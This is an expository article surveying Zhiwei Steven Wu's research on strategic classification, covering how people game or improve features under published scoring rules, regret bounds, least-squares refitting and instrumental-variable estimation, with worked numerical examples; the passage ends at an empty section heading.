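# Zhiwei Steven Wu's research on strategic classification and learning from strategic agents

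## How people respond to a scoring rule

Strategic classification is the study of prediction when people change their features in response to the rule that scores them. A feature is any measured fact that enters the score, such as a grade, a test result, or the number of credit cards someone holds. The decision-maker, such as a bank or a university, sets the rule. The agents are the people it scores, and they can change their features by spending time, effort or money.

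Most machine learning assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the training data. A bank that fits a loan rule to ten years of repayment records assumes that next year's applicants will resemble earlier ones, but applicants who know something about the rule have a reason to look different. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (Dong, Roth and colleagues, 2017) mentions home buyers who sign up for extra credit cards to raise their credit score, and spammers who edit their emails to get past a filter. Suppose people with several cards repaid more reliably in the bank's records. Once people open cards to get the loan, the number of cards predicts repayment much less reliably.

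University admissions have the same problem. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, cite the finding that children do better at school when their parents own many books, and note that parents could buy an attic full of unread books before an admissions decision. Podimata (2025), in the survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning*, adds the example of applicants who switch schools to get a better class rank. Economists call the general pattern Goodhart's law: a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

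Many lenders defend their scoring rules by keeping them secret, but Hardt and colleagues doubt that this works. Information about a rule can leak, outsiders can often infer the rule from the decisions, and regulation requires disclosure in some areas.

At least one good field experiment has measured how much accuracy a decision-maker loses in practice. In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) built a smartphone app that imitates the "digital credit" products common in developing countries, which turn a person's phone use into a credit score. They recruited 1,557 people in Kenya and offered them money if the app classified them as, say, a high earner. Some participants knew only what the app was predicting. Others also saw the formula in everyday language, with sliders that showed how the payout would change with more calls or fewer texts. Disclosing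 the formula cut the predictive performance of standard machine-learning rules by 23% on average.

Individual rules vary widely around that average. The online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026), a later version of the study, uses a fitted model of behaviour to predict the error of individual rules. Disclosure raises the typical error from $3.57 to $3.88 for a standard rule that estimates income, but only from $4.97 to $4.99 for one that estimates intelligence. For an income rule that the researchers designed to account for people's responses, the error stays near $3.59 with or without disclosure, so some of the loss seems avoidable.

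### The 2016 formulation

In a 2016 conference paper, Hardt and colleagues gave the field its name and its basic model. The model is a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits to a move and the other sees it before responding. The decision-maker, called Jury, publishes a classifier that labels every possible set of features +1 (accept) or −1 (reject). The agent, called Contestant, sees the classifier and may change its features from x to x′, at a cost that depends on both. Jury then classifies x′.

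Jury's payoff is the probability that the label it assigns to the changed features matches the true label of the original ones. Contestant's payoff is the assigned label minus the cost of changing the features. Going from −1 to +1 adds 2 before that cost, so a Contestant whom Jury would otherwise reject finds the lowest-cost acceptable features x′ and moves there if the cost is less than 2.

Suppose, for illustration, that the students who will do well are exactly those from homes with at least 50 books, and that a book costs 0.04 in units of Contestant's payoff. If Jury publishes the true threshold of 50, a family with one book buys 49 more for 1.96 and gets in. If Jury instead publishes a threshold of 99, a family with 50 books still finds it worthwhile to buy 49 more, but a family with 49 books would have to buy 50 for exactly 2, and does not. The higher threshold therefore classifies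 everyone correctly. It also makes qualified families pay for books they do not need, a side effect that Milli and colleagues studied in 2019 as the social cost of strategic classification.

Jury needs a lot of information to pick the number 99. In the full-information version of the game, Jury knows the cost function, the distribution of original features and the true classifier. In the more realistic version, Jury doesn't know the distribution or the true classifier, but can draw labelled examples whose features nobody has yet altered. Both versions assume that Jury knows the cost function and that it is the same for every agent. Dong and colleagues drop this assumption. Contestant sees the full published classifier.

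Hardt and colleagues show that how well Jury can do with that knowledge depends on the form of the costs. They call a cost separable if it equals a number for the destination minus a number for the starting point, or zero if that difference is negative. The cost of buying books is separable. For separable costs, they give an efficient algorithm whose accuracy can be made as close as desired to the best any classifier could reach when agents respond to it. For general costs, even ones that behave like ordinary distances, they prove that getting close to the best accuracy is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm is expected to work in every case. They also tested their method on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, using a deliberately approximate cost function. It beat a standard classifier even when spammers did only a little gaming.

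### The best response under quadratic cost

When the only outcomes are acceptance and rejection, agents either change their features just enough to reach the threshold or do nothing. Much of the later work, including three of the four papers by Wu discussed below, uses a smoother model in which the agent cares about the score itself. The rule is a vector w with one weight per feature, and an agent with features x gets the score w·x, the sum of each feature times its weight. The agent's best response is the change in features that maximizes the score minus the cost of the change.

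A common choice of cost is half the squared distance between the old and new features. Harris, Ngo and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Instrumental Variable Regression*, who apply the same form to effort, note how widespread it is in this literature. The agent then chooses x′ to maximise

w·x′ − ½‖x′ − x‖².

This expression splits into one piece per feature, so the agent can treat the features separately. For feature k the piece is wₖx′ₖ − ½(x′ₖ − xₖ)². Its derivative with respect to x′ₖ is wₖ − (x′ₖ − xₖ), which is zero when x′ₖ = xₖ + wₖ. The second derivative is −1, so this point is a maximum, and it is the only one. Putting the features back together gives

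x′ = x + w.

This is because the first small step takes almost no effort and each further step takes more. The agent stops where the effort of one more unit of change would equal the amount it adds to the score, which is the weight.

Under the rule w = (0.3, 0.1), an agent at x = (0.5, 0.4) scores 0.15 + 0.04 = 0.19. The agent's best response is to move to (0.8, 0.5), which raises the score to 0.29. The move costs ½(0.09 + 0.01) = 0.05, which leaves 0.24. Moving twice as far, to (1.1, 0.6), would raise the score to 0.39 but cost 0.20, which leaves 0.19, the same as staying still.

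The shift does not depend on where the agent starts. If everyone has this same cost function, everyone's score rises by the same amount, w·w, and the ranking of applicants does not change. A bank could undo the effect by raising its cut-off. In this simple model, then, responses change the ranking only when agents differ, for example because one applicant can change a feature at half the cost of another and so moves it twice as far.

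Some features are also harder to change than others. In the Kenyan experiment, the estimated cost coefficient for outgoing calls was about fourteen times that for outgoing texts, so equal weights on both would shift texts about fourteen times as much as calls.

Real people are unlikely to follow the formula exactly. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) cites recent evidence that human responses differ substantially from the rational best response. The Kenyan researchers rounded the weights before showing them to anyone, because people in their focus groups had struggled with decimals. The step to x + w is best read as a baseline that keeps the mathematics tractable.

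### Gaming and improvement

In the 2016 model, the true label depends only on an agent's original features, so nothing the agent does can change it. This is reasonable for spam, since a spammer who rewords a message is still sending spam. But a student who responds to an admissions rule by studying harder may become a better student, and the model leaves this out.

Kleinberg and Raghavan distinguished gaming from improvement, as Harris, Heidari and Wu (2021) recount in *Stateful Strategic Regression*. Gaming means changing a feature in a way that raises the score but not the real outcome, while improvement makes the real outcome better. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's classroom example, a teacher grades a student on a test and on homework, and the student can study, copy answers during the test, or look up the homework online.

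Harris, Heidari and Wu extend this model to several rounds in which effort can accumulate, so studying now also raises later grades, while answers have to be copied again each time. They show that with more rounds the teacher can induce a wider range of effort. In one case, the teacher can get a student to study over several rounds even though no grading rule could do so in a single round.

When outcomes are linear, this distinction can be calculated. Suppose the real outcome is w*·x plus noise, where the true weights w* give the effect of changing each feature. A change Δ in the features raises the score by w·Δ and the outcome by w*·Δ. In the numerical example above, the agent responded to the rule (0.3, 0.1) with the change (0.3, 0.1), which raised the score by 0.10. If the true weights are (0, 0.5), the outcome rises by 0.05, all of it through the second feature. The larger change, in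 the first feature, is pure gaming because it raises the score without affecting the outcome.

This calculation simplifies by treating each feature as a means of either gaming or improvement. A student can raise the same exam score by learning the material or by cheating. In *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics*, Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues (2021) assume that agents make real changes to their features, which excludes cheating from their model. Researchers are still working on how best to model the mixture of gaming and improvement. For instance, *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) studies yes-or-no classification in which a single action can change both the observed features and the underlying outcome.

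### Two features that past data cannot separate

A decision-maker who wants to reward improvement needs to know the true weights, and the usual way to estimate weights is least squares. Given past agents with features x₁, …, xₙ and outcomes y₁, …, yₙ, least squares picks the w that minimises the sum of squared prediction errors,

(w·x₁ − y₁)² + … + (w·xₙ − yₙ)².

Bechavod and colleagues show how this can go wrong with an example that has two features, which are always identical in past data. The true weights are (1, 0), so only the first feature affects the outcome. The first could be high-school grades and the second the make of car in which the parents drive to the university's visit day. The paper itself uses the car to illustrate a proxy, though there the match with grades is looser. In this data, any pair of weights that add up to 1, such as (0.5, 0.5), gives every past applicant the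 same score as (1, 0), and so has zero error when there is no noise. More data of the same kind would not help, because every new applicant would again have two equal features.

An agent at (0.4, 0.4) faces the rule (0.5, 0.5) and raises only the second feature, to 0.8. The score rises from 0.4 to 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6, but the true outcome stays at 0.4. The table shows this agent alongside some past applicants and an agent who raises only the first feature.

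| Features | True outcome | Score under (1, 0) | Score under (0.5, 0.5) | Score under (0, 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0.2, 0.2), past | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| (0.4, 0.4), past | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| (0.7, 0.7), past | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| (0.4, 0.8), second feature raised | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| (0.8, 0.4), first feature raised | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The rule (0.5, 0.5) gives too high a score to the agent who games and too low a score to the one who improves. In general, if an agent raises the second feature by some amount, the error of a rule (α, 1 − α) is 1 − α times that amount. The error is zero only at α = 1, which is the true rule.

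The example depends on the agent changing only one feature. Under the quadratic cost in the previous derivation, the agent would add 0.5 to both features and reach (0.9, 0.9), where the score and the true outcome are both 0.9. The two features would still be identical, so the mistake in the rule would remain undetected. Bechavod and colleagues instead give each agent a fixed budget, which the agent spends entirely on the feature that raises the score most per unit of cost. When the weights are equal and the second feature has the lower cost, agents change that feature, and the resulting mismatch between score and outcome lets a decision-maker recover the true weights.

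### Wu's four papers

Zhiwei Steven Wu is a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. He has written four papers with several groups of co-authors, and each paper relaxes or exploits a different part of the model above.

Dong, Roth, Schutzman, Waggoner and Wu (*Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences*) study how a decision-maker can learn a good classifier without knowing the agents' original features or what it costs them to change those features. Bechavod, Ligett, Wu and Ziani (*Gaming Helps!*) ask whether a decision-maker who keeps refitting a rule by least squares will discover which features actually affect the outcome. Bechavod, Podimata, Wu and Ziani (*Information Discrepancy in Strategic Learning*, 2021) ask who improves and who falls behind when agents cannot see the rule and must infer it from their peers' experience. Harris, Ngo, Stapleton, Heidari and Wu (*Strategic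 Instrumental Variable Regression*) study how to recover the true weights when an unobserved trait, such as a student's family background, affects both the features and the outcome.

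## Learning a classifier without knowing what manipulation costs

A bank doesn't know what it costs an applicant to open another credit card, or what the applicant's file looked like before they did. In the model Dong and colleagues presented in 2018, the decision-maker makes up for this by repeatedly adjusting its rule and watching how people respond.

The approach comes from work on pricing. In *Watch and Learn*, Roth, Ullman and Wu (2016) study a retailer who doesn't know how much a buyer values each good, but can set prices, see what the buyer purchases and try again. Economists say that such purchases reveal the buyer's preferences. In classification, the learner chooses a classifier instead of prices and sees altered features instead of purchases.

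### The model and its benchmark

The interaction runs for n rounds. In each round, the decision-maker posts a linear rule w, and one agent arrives with original features x, a true label y of +1 or −1, and their own cost function. Agents with label +1 send x unaltered, while agents with label −1 send x′, their best response to w. The decision-maker receives these features and then learns the label, but never sees a negative agent's original features or any agent's costs. The results hold for any sequence of agents, even one chosen by an adversary, as long as the adversary doesn't react to the posted rules.

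Dong and colleagues let only negative agents manipulate because they have cases like spam in mind. If everyone manipulated, the best filter might be accurate only if ordinary people also reworded their emails to get past it. The assumption that only negative agents manipulate fits lending less well. As Podimata notes, qualified people may also want to manipulate if they know the rule would reject them.

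The decision-maker's loss in a round can be the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y(w·x′)). It is zero when the score is on the correct side of zero by at least 1, and otherwise equals the shortfall. For a negative agent, the hinge loss is max(0, 1 + w·x′). The results also cover logistic loss, a smoother alternative.

If a negative agent has a single feature, x = −1, and the quadratic cost from the previous section, it moves to x′ = −1 + w. Its score is then −w + w², and the loss is 1 − w + w².

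| Rule w | Submitted feature x′ | Loss if the agent had stayed at −1 | Actual loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A decision-maker who ignores gaming would choose w = 1, expecting no loss, but the agent would move all the way to the boundary and the loss would be 1. A rule that ignores the feature altogether has the same loss. The best rule, w = 0.5, has a loss of 0.75.

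Stackelberg regret measures how far a decision-maker falls short of the best fixed rule, taking into account that agents would have responded differently to that rule. Write x′ₜ(w) for the features that agent t would send under the rule w, and ℓ for the loss. Then

Stackelberg regret = Σₜ ℓ(wₜ, x′ₜ(wₜ), yₜ) − min over w of Σₜ ℓ(w, x′ₜ(w), yₜ),

where both sums run over all n rounds. If the agent above turns up 100 times and the decision-maker always posts w = 1, the total loss is 100. The best fixed rule would have lost 75, so the regret is 25. Balcan and colleagues had used an equivalent notion in 2015 for security games, in which a defender allocates guards and an attacker responds. The goal is regret that grows more slowly than n, because the average regret per round then shrinks towards zero.

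### Why the loss stays convex

A function is convex if its graph never rises above the straight line between two of its points. Every local minimum of a convex loss is also a global minimum, so a decision-maker who keeps adjusting the rule to reduce the loss ends up near the best rule. The hinge loss is convex in w when the features are fixed, but here the features depend on w, so the loss might not be convex. Most of the theory in the 2018 paper is about finding manipulation costs for which it is still convex.

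Let Δ be the agent's change in features and f(Δ) its cost. The agent's net gain from the change is w·Δ − f(Δ). Let G(w) be the largest possible net gain. For any fixed Δ, the net gain is linear in w, and the maximum of linear functions is convex, so G is convex.

The loss, however, depends on the whole rise in the score, w·Δ, without the cost taken off. Suppose that f is a norm raised to a power r greater than 1, up to a constant factor. (A norm is a measure of length, such as ordinary distance, under which a change twice as large is twice as long.) Scaling the best change by a factor a then gives a net gain of a(w·Δ) − aʳf(Δ). Since a = 1 is the best choice, the derivative there is zero, which means that w·Δ = r·f(Δ). The cost therefore eats up exactly 1/r of the rise in the score, and the rise is r/(r − 1) times the net gain:

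w·x′ = w·x + (r/(r − 1))·G(w).

The score after manipulation is thus convex in w, because it is the sum of a linear function and a convex one. A negative agent's loss is a convex, nondecreasing function of the score, so it is also convex in w. With the quadratic cost, r = 2 and the second term is w·w, as in the previous section. Agents can have different costs, since a sum of convex losses is still convex.

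If the power is 1, the agent may have no best response. With one feature and a cost of |Δ|, a change of Δ > 0 brings a net gain of (w − 1)Δ. An agent facing w = 0.9 therefore makes no change, but an agent facing w = 1.2 gains 2 from a change of 10 and 20 from a change of 100, and can always gain more from a larger change. With a power above 1, each further step costs more than the one before, so the agent eventually stops. The change can still be large if the power is only slightly above 1. At r = 1.1, an agent facing w = 1.5 raises the score by about 86.

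The argument also requires that only negative agents manipulate, an assumption Dong and colleagues justify by what a spam filter should do. If positive agents responded in the same way, their loss under quadratic cost would be max(0, 1 − w·x − w·w), which is concave wherever it is above zero.

### Finding the slope from single losses

The decision-maker can compute the slope of the loss exactly when a positive agent arrives, because that agent's features would have been the same under any rule. When a negative agent arrives, the decision-maker learns only the loss for the rule it posted, not how the agent's features would have changed under another rule.

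A decision-maker who treats the submitted features as fixed can change w in the wrong direction. At w = 0.8, the agent in the table submits −0.2. If that submission were fixed, the loss would be 1 − 0.2w, and the decision-maker should raise w. But the submission depends on w, so the actual loss is 1 − w + w². Its slope at w = 0.8 is 0.6, so the decision-maker should lower w.

Dong and colleagues adapt a 2005 method by Flaxman, Kalai and McMahan that estimates slopes from single values of the loss. Each round goes as follows:

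1. Draw a random direction S of length 1 and post the rule w + εS, where ε is a small number.
2. Receive the agent's features and label, and record the loss.
3. If the label is +1, let g be a subgradient of the loss at w. (This is the ordinary slope, or any of the permissible slopes where the graph has a kink.) If the label is −1, let g be (d/ε) × loss × S, where d is the number of features.
4. Replace w by w − ηg, where η is a small step size, and return to the nearest allowed rule if this goes outside the allowed set.

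In the example, let w = 0.8 and ε = 0.1. With one feature, S is +1 or −1 with equal probability, so the decision-maker posts either 0.9 or 0.7. Posting 0.9 gives a loss of 0.91 and g = 9.1, and posting 0.7 gives a loss of 0.79 and g = −7.9. The average value of g is 0.6, which is the true slope. In general, the average equals the slope of a slightly smoothed version of the loss.

A single estimate is still very poor, since both 9.1 and −7.9 are far from 0.6. A larger ε would make the estimates less noisy, but the decision-maker would then post rules further from the one it thinks best. The algorithm balances the two errors by making ε proportional to n^(−1/4).

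Agents have to see the rule with the random change included. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (Hutton, Melrod and Shao, 2026) cites a result by Ahmadi and colleagues that, in a related model, regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds if agents know only the probabilities with which the decision-maker picks its rule. A bank would therefore have to publish a slightly different formula for every applicant, which seems impractical.

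### What the regret rates amount to

The expected Stackelberg regret is of order √n if no agents are strategic, and of order √d·n^(3/4) if a constant fraction are. In between, the √d·n^(3/4) term is proportional to the fourth root of the strategic fraction, so when 1% of agents are strategic, it is still about a third of its size when all of them are.

Ignoring constants, the √n rate gives an average regret of 0.01 per round at n = 10,000. The other rate gives 0.1 × √d, which is about 0.14 with two features and 0.32 with ten. The rule w = 0 has a hinge loss of exactly 1 in every round, so its regret is at most 1 per round. A regret of 0.32 is a real improvement on that, but it isn't small. The constants can also be large, for instance when some combination of features costs almost nothing to change. The √d factor holds for costs based on ordinary distance and some other norms, but the dependence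 on d is worse for others.

Dong and colleagues point out that a 2017 method by Bubeck, Lee and Eldan would give a rate of d^9.5·√n, up to logarithmic factors, even if every agent is strategic. For one feature, this is better than the √d·n^(3/4) rate. Over 10,000 rounds, it comes to about 7 per round for two features, which is worse than the guarantee for w = 0, and about 30 million per round for ten. With two features, n would have to exceed d^36, or roughly 70 billion rounds, before it became better than √d·n^(3/4), and the threshold grows with d. The √d·n^(3/4) rate is therefore more useful for any realistic number of applicants when there is more than one feature.

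### Agents who only want to be accepted

These results assume that agents value every extra point of score and that the decision-maker measures loss on a continuous scale. But many applicants care only about being accepted, and many decision-makers just count mistakes. Dong and colleagues list this case as an open problem because the loss is no longer convex.

Chen, Liu and Podimata (2020) study this problem in *Learning Strategy-Aware Linear Classifiers*. Their agents can move their features by a distance of at most δ, and the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. They first show that a decision-maker can't simply rely on standard online learning, which aims for low external regret. External regret compares the decision-maker's loss with that of the best fixed rule on the features agents submitted, as if agents would have submitted the same features under any rule.

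Their proof uses two rules and four types of agent, and qualified agents also manipulate. The table gives the share of agents that each rule misclassifies.

| Agents respond to | Mistakes by rule A | Mistakes by rule B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rule A | 20% | 5% |
| Rule B | 90% | 25% |

Rule A is better than rule B because its error rate is 20% when agents respond to it, while B's is 25%. But a decision-maker who posts A and studies the submitted features finds that B would have had an error rate of only 5% on them. After switching to B, the decision-maker finds that A would have had an error rate of 90% on the new data, and so stays with B. In this example, for any sequence of rules, if either external regret or Stackelberg regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the other grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

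The two kinds of regret also conflict when the loss isn't a count of mistakes. In the one-feature example above, with w between 0 and 1, the external regret per round is (1 − w)² and the Stackelberg regret is (w − 0.5)². External regret is zero only at w = 1, and Stackelberg regret is zero only at w = 0.5. A decision-maker who treats the submitted features as given would move to w = 1, where the loss is 1, and see no reason to change the rule.

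Chen and colleagues use the limit on manipulation to keep Stackelberg regret low without convexity. If an agent submits x′, the original features lie within δ of x′, so whatever the agent would have submitted under another rule lies within 2δ of x′. The decision-maker therefore knows how any rule whose boundary is more than 2δ from x′ would have classified the agent, and can work out that rule's loss without having posted it. Their algorithm, Grinder, uses this to divide the set of possible rules into ever smaller pieces. Its regret grows roughly with √n, multiplied by a factor that depends on how small the smallest piece becomes. Hutton and colleagues note that in adversarial cases the bound can become proportional to n, at which point it guarantees nothing.

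Grinder also needs to know δ. Hutton and colleagues get a rate of √(n·log N) for N candidate rules, which matches what is possible without strategic agents, but they assume that the decision-maker knows exactly which features each agent could change into which others. They cite an impossibility result by Shao and colleagues showing that, without this knowledge, the number of mistakes has to grow in proportion to N. One exception, described by Podimata, is an algorithm by Ahmadi and colleagues that handles an unknown cost of manipulation when a clear margin separates qualified from unqualified agents. But most of the later guarantees for accept-or-reject decisions rely on knowledge about manipulation that the method in the 2018 paper was designed to work without.

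### Outcomes that the decision-maker never sees

In the 2018 model, the decision-maker learns every agent's true label. That is plausible for spam, where someone can check a blocked email, but a bank never finds out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. *Strategic Apple Tasting* (Harris, Podimata and Wu, 2023) studies the second case. The title refers to learning whether an apple is good only by tasting it.

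They use a stricter benchmark, which they call strategic regret. It compares the decision-maker's total reward with what the best fixed policy would have earned if every agent had submitted their original features. Stackelberg regret can't be larger than strategic regret, because a decision-maker does at least as well with honest agents as with strategic ones.

Their main algorithm raises the acceptance threshold just enough that nobody below the original threshold can reach it by moving a distance δ. Agents who score strictly above the raised threshold had no need to manipulate, and Harris and colleagues assume that agents make no more effort than they need to. The decision-maker can therefore treat these agents' features as genuine and use only them to fit its next rule by least squares. Including manipulated features would bias the estimate, however many agents there were.

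If agents are drawn at random from a sufficiently varied population, the strategic regret over n agents is of order √n, up to logarithmic factors. If an adversary chooses them, a different algorithm achieves regret of n^((d+1)/(d+2)), where d is the number of features. With ten features and 10,000 agents, that is about 0.46 per agent. This algorithm's computing time grows exponentially with d.

The √n rate leaves out a factor of about d^(5/2)/(1 − δ)^(d/2), where the features are scaled to have length 1. With ten features and δ = 0.5, this factor is about 10,000. Harris and colleagues therefore offer an alternative with a rate of d·n^(2/3). The decision-maker accepts everyone for an initial period, so that nobody has a reason to manipulate, and then fixes a rule. In the ten-feature example, the alternative has the better guarantee until n reaches about 10^18. Both methods need to know δ,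 although the main algorithm still works, with more regret, if the decision-maker overestimates it.

### People who do not respond exactly

Dong and colleagues end by asking what happens if agents only roughly maximise their utility. The method in *Watch and Learn* still works when a buyer does this, but it applies to a single buyer whose preferences stay the same, while the classification problem has a new agent every round.

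Some deviations from the best-response formula do no harm. If the agent in the one-feature example always moves k times the distance given by the formula, the loss is 1 − w + kw², which is still convex, and the algorithm can run without the value of k. An agent who ignores small incentives is more of a problem. Suppose the agent does nothing while w is at most 0.3 and gives the usual best response above that. The loss falls to 0.70 at w = 0.3, jumps to about 0.79, and then falls again to 0.75 at w = 0.5. A decision-maker who starts to the right of the jump and follows the slope can settle at 0.5 and miss the lower loss at w = 0.3.

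*Beyond Rational Illusion* models such behaviour using prospect theory, a psychological account of how people judge gains and losses. Its agents count effort as a loss and by default give losses 2.25 times the weight of gains. They have only a rough idea of how close they are to acceptance, and they overestimate small chances. A rule designed for rational agents can then fail by rejecting qualified people, because its threshold is set high to stop manipulation that never happens, or by accepting agents who change their features more than the rational model predicts.

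On six datasets, one of them synthetic, classifiers designed for rational agents lost 5.5 to 8.4 percentage points of accuracy when the simulated agents behaved in this biased way. Classifiers designed for the biased agents did 9 to 13 points better against them. The second comparison favours the new method, because its designers built both the classifier and the simulated agents around the same psychological effects. The experiments show that a wrong model of behaviour can reduce a classifier's accuracy, but they don't show that real applicants have these biases.

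*Beyond Rational Illusion* fits its model to real people by estimating the psychological parameters from pairs of original and altered features. The decision-maker in Dong and colleagues' 2018 paper sees only the altered features, so it also lacks the data to fit the model this way.

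## Using people's responses to find which features matter

Dong and colleagues treat every change of features as gaming, so their decision-maker studies responses only to limit the damage. If changes can also affect the real outcome, the decision-maker can learn from them which features matter. In the earlier example, students who work for better high-school grades go on to do better at university, while students who rent a better car for the visit day don't, so after a few years the university can learn that grades matter and cars don't.

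### Refitting the rule in batches

In *Gaming Helps!*, Bechavod and colleagues ask how much of this a decision-maker learns just by refitting its rule as new data come in. In their model, n agents arrive in batches of m, and everyone in a batch faces the same rule w. As before, an agent's outcome is w*·x′ plus noise. After each batch, the decision-maker runs least squares on all agents so far and posts the result as the next rule.

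Agents put all their effort into the feature that raises their score most per unit of effort, so a feature with too much weight draws their effort. Outcomes then rise less than the rule predicts, and the next fit lowers that weight.

Rewarding one feature at a time would be a more direct test. Bechavod and colleagues didn't use this approach because a bank is unlikely to lend while ignoring most of what it knows about its customers. Refitting is more natural, but it makes the proof harder because the rule in each batch depends on earlier agents' data, so standard results for independent observations don't apply.

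Their recovery theorem covers the features that at least one agent has changed. With high probability, the Euclidean norm of the errors in those features' weights is at most of order √(dn)/m, up to logarithmic factors, where d is the number of features and n is the number of agents so far. With a few large batches, m is a fixed share of n and the error shrinks like 1/√n, the usual rate for least squares. The guarantee is weaker with many small batches, because agents may put effort into a feature in only one or two of them. For example, once the fit shows that cars don't matter, their weight drops to nearly zero, students stop renting them, and the evidence about cars stops growing.

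The theorem doesn't cover features that nobody changes. Suppose three features are always equal in the original data, only the first one matters, and agents change only that one. Every rule with weights (1, c, −c) then fits perfectly, so the decision-maker learns the first weight but can tell only that the other two add up to zero.

### When refitting gets stuck

Refitting can also keep agents from ever trying a feature. In an example by Bechavod and colleagues, the true weights are (1, 2), and there is no noise. All agents start at (0, 0) and can raise either feature by 1. If the first rule gives more weight to feature 1, everyone moves to (1, 0) and gets an outcome of 1.

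These data fix the first weight at 1 but do not determine the second. A common way to choose among equally good fits is to take the shortest weight vector (the one with the smallest norm), which is (1, 0) here. With these weights, agents again change only feature 1, so the next fit is also (1, 0). Every agent ends up with an outcome of 1, although the same effort on feature 2 would have given 2.

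Bechavod and colleagues solve this by adding a large weight α in a direction that the data have not yet covered. In the example, this direction is (0, 1), so the rule becomes (1, α). The table uses α = 3.

| Posted rule | Agents move to | Outcome | Rules that fit all data so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0.6, 0.5), first batch | (1, 0) | 1 | (1, any number) |
| (1, 0), smallest norm | (1, 0) | 1 | (1, any number) |
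| (1, 3), with added weight | (0, 1) | 2 | (1, 2) only |

The added weight α doesn't change any past agent's score, since they all had zero in feature 2. But α must be large enough that agents prefer to change feature 2. At α = 0.5, they would still prefer feature 1, and if feature 2 cost five times as much to change, α would have to exceed 5. The decision-maker therefore needs either a rough idea of the costs or a very large α. But a large α makes the scores badly wrong for a whole batch of agents. Under the weights (1, 10), for example, an agent who moves to (0, 1) has a score of 10 and an outcome of 2.

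The method also doesn't specify whether the added weight should be positive or negative. Under (1, −3), agents would lower feature 2 to −1 and get an outcome of −2. The decision-maker would learn just as much, but the agents would be worse off.

With this tie-breaking rule, d batches are enough for agents to try every feature. The best batch size is then about n/d, and the error over all the weights is at most of order

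d·√(d·log d / n).

For two features and 10,000 agents, the error is about 0.02, ignoring constants. But the theorem also requires batches of at least order d²√n, so when m = n/d, n must be at least of order d⁶. For ten features that is a million agents, and the error is then about 0.05.

Exact ties are also rare in real records. If grades and cars vary independently of each other, even slightly, least squares has a single solution and the method adds no extra weight. The guarantee still holds, but its constant can be very large when two features are almost identical and agents change only one of them.

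The model's exclusion of cheating is important because cheating can't show which features matter. Cheating on an exam leaves the student's outcome the same whether or not the exam measures something important. Worse, if the decision-maker mistook cheating for real change, a useful exam would look as irrelevant as the car.

### Traits that affect both features and outcomes

*Gaming Helps!* assumes that the noise in the outcome averages zero whatever an agent's features are. This is unlikely to hold in admissions. Students from well-off families tend to have higher scores on the SAT, a US admissions test, and may also do better at university for reasons unrelated to the test. Family background is then a confounder, and least squares attributes some of its effect to the SAT, an error that more data of the same kind doesn't remove.

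*Strategic Instrumental Variable Regression*, by Harris and colleagues, handles confounders by using changes in the rule. An agent's features after the response are x′ = x + Mw, where the matrix M describes how effort changes the features (in the simplest case, this is x + w, as before). The outcome is w*·x′ + u, where u is everything else that affects it. Background can influence x, M and u, and the decision-maker sees none of the three.

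In statistics, an instrument is a variable that shifts the features without being tied to the confounder. Harris and colleagues' main observation is that the posted rule can serve as one, for these reasons:

- It moves the features, because agents respond to it.
- It affects the outcome only through the features. A formula in an admissions brochure doesn't raise anyone's university grades unless they do something about it.
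- It is independent of the agents' backgrounds, provided that the decision-maker chooses it without regard to who is applying.

Suppose there is one feature with a true effect of 0, and the university posts a weight of 1 to two applicants and a weight of 2 to two others. Each pair has one advantaged and one disadvantaged applicant.

| Posted weight | Background | Feature after response | Outcome |
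| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Advantaged | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | Advantaged | 4 | 1 |
| 1 | Disadvantaged | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | Disadvantaged | 2 | 0 |

Least squares with a constant term compares applicants with high and low values of the feature. The average feature is 2.5 and the average outcome is 0.5. The products of each applicant's two deviations from these averages sum to 2, and the squared deviations of the feature sum to 5, so the estimated effect is 2/5 = 0.4, all of it due to background.

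The instrumental-variable estimate instead compares averages under the two rules. When the weight goes from 1 to 2, the average feature rises from 2 to 3 and the average outcome stays at 0.5, so the estimate is 0/1 = 0, which is correct. If the true effect were 0.5, the average outcome would rise by 0.5 and the estimate would be 0.5, while least squares would give 0.9.

The comparison fails if the rule depends on who is applying. Suppose the university posts a weight of 2 only to advantaged applicants and a weight of 1 only to disadvantaged ones. As the weight goes from 1 to 2, the feature rises from 1 to 4 and the outcome from 0 to 1, so the estimate is 1/3. A university's historical data would have this problem if it had changed its formula because its applicants were becoming richer.

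With several features, the method is called two-stage least squares:

1. Regress the features on the posted weights. The slopes form a matrix A, which says how much each feature changes on average when each weight goes up by 1.
2. Regress the outcomes on the posted weights. This gives a vector h of slopes, which estimates Aw*.
3. Solve Aw = h for w, which is the estimate of the true weights.

Harris and colleagues prove that when each weight in the rule is random with variance σ², the error for n applicants with d features is at most of order √d/(σ²√n), up to logarithmic factors. Halving the standard deviation σ therefore quadruples the bound, and offsetting that takes 16 times as many applicants. The bound seems pessimistic about this effect, because with one feature and the same response from everyone, halving σ only doubles the typical error, which four times as many applicants would offset.

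### The admissions experiment

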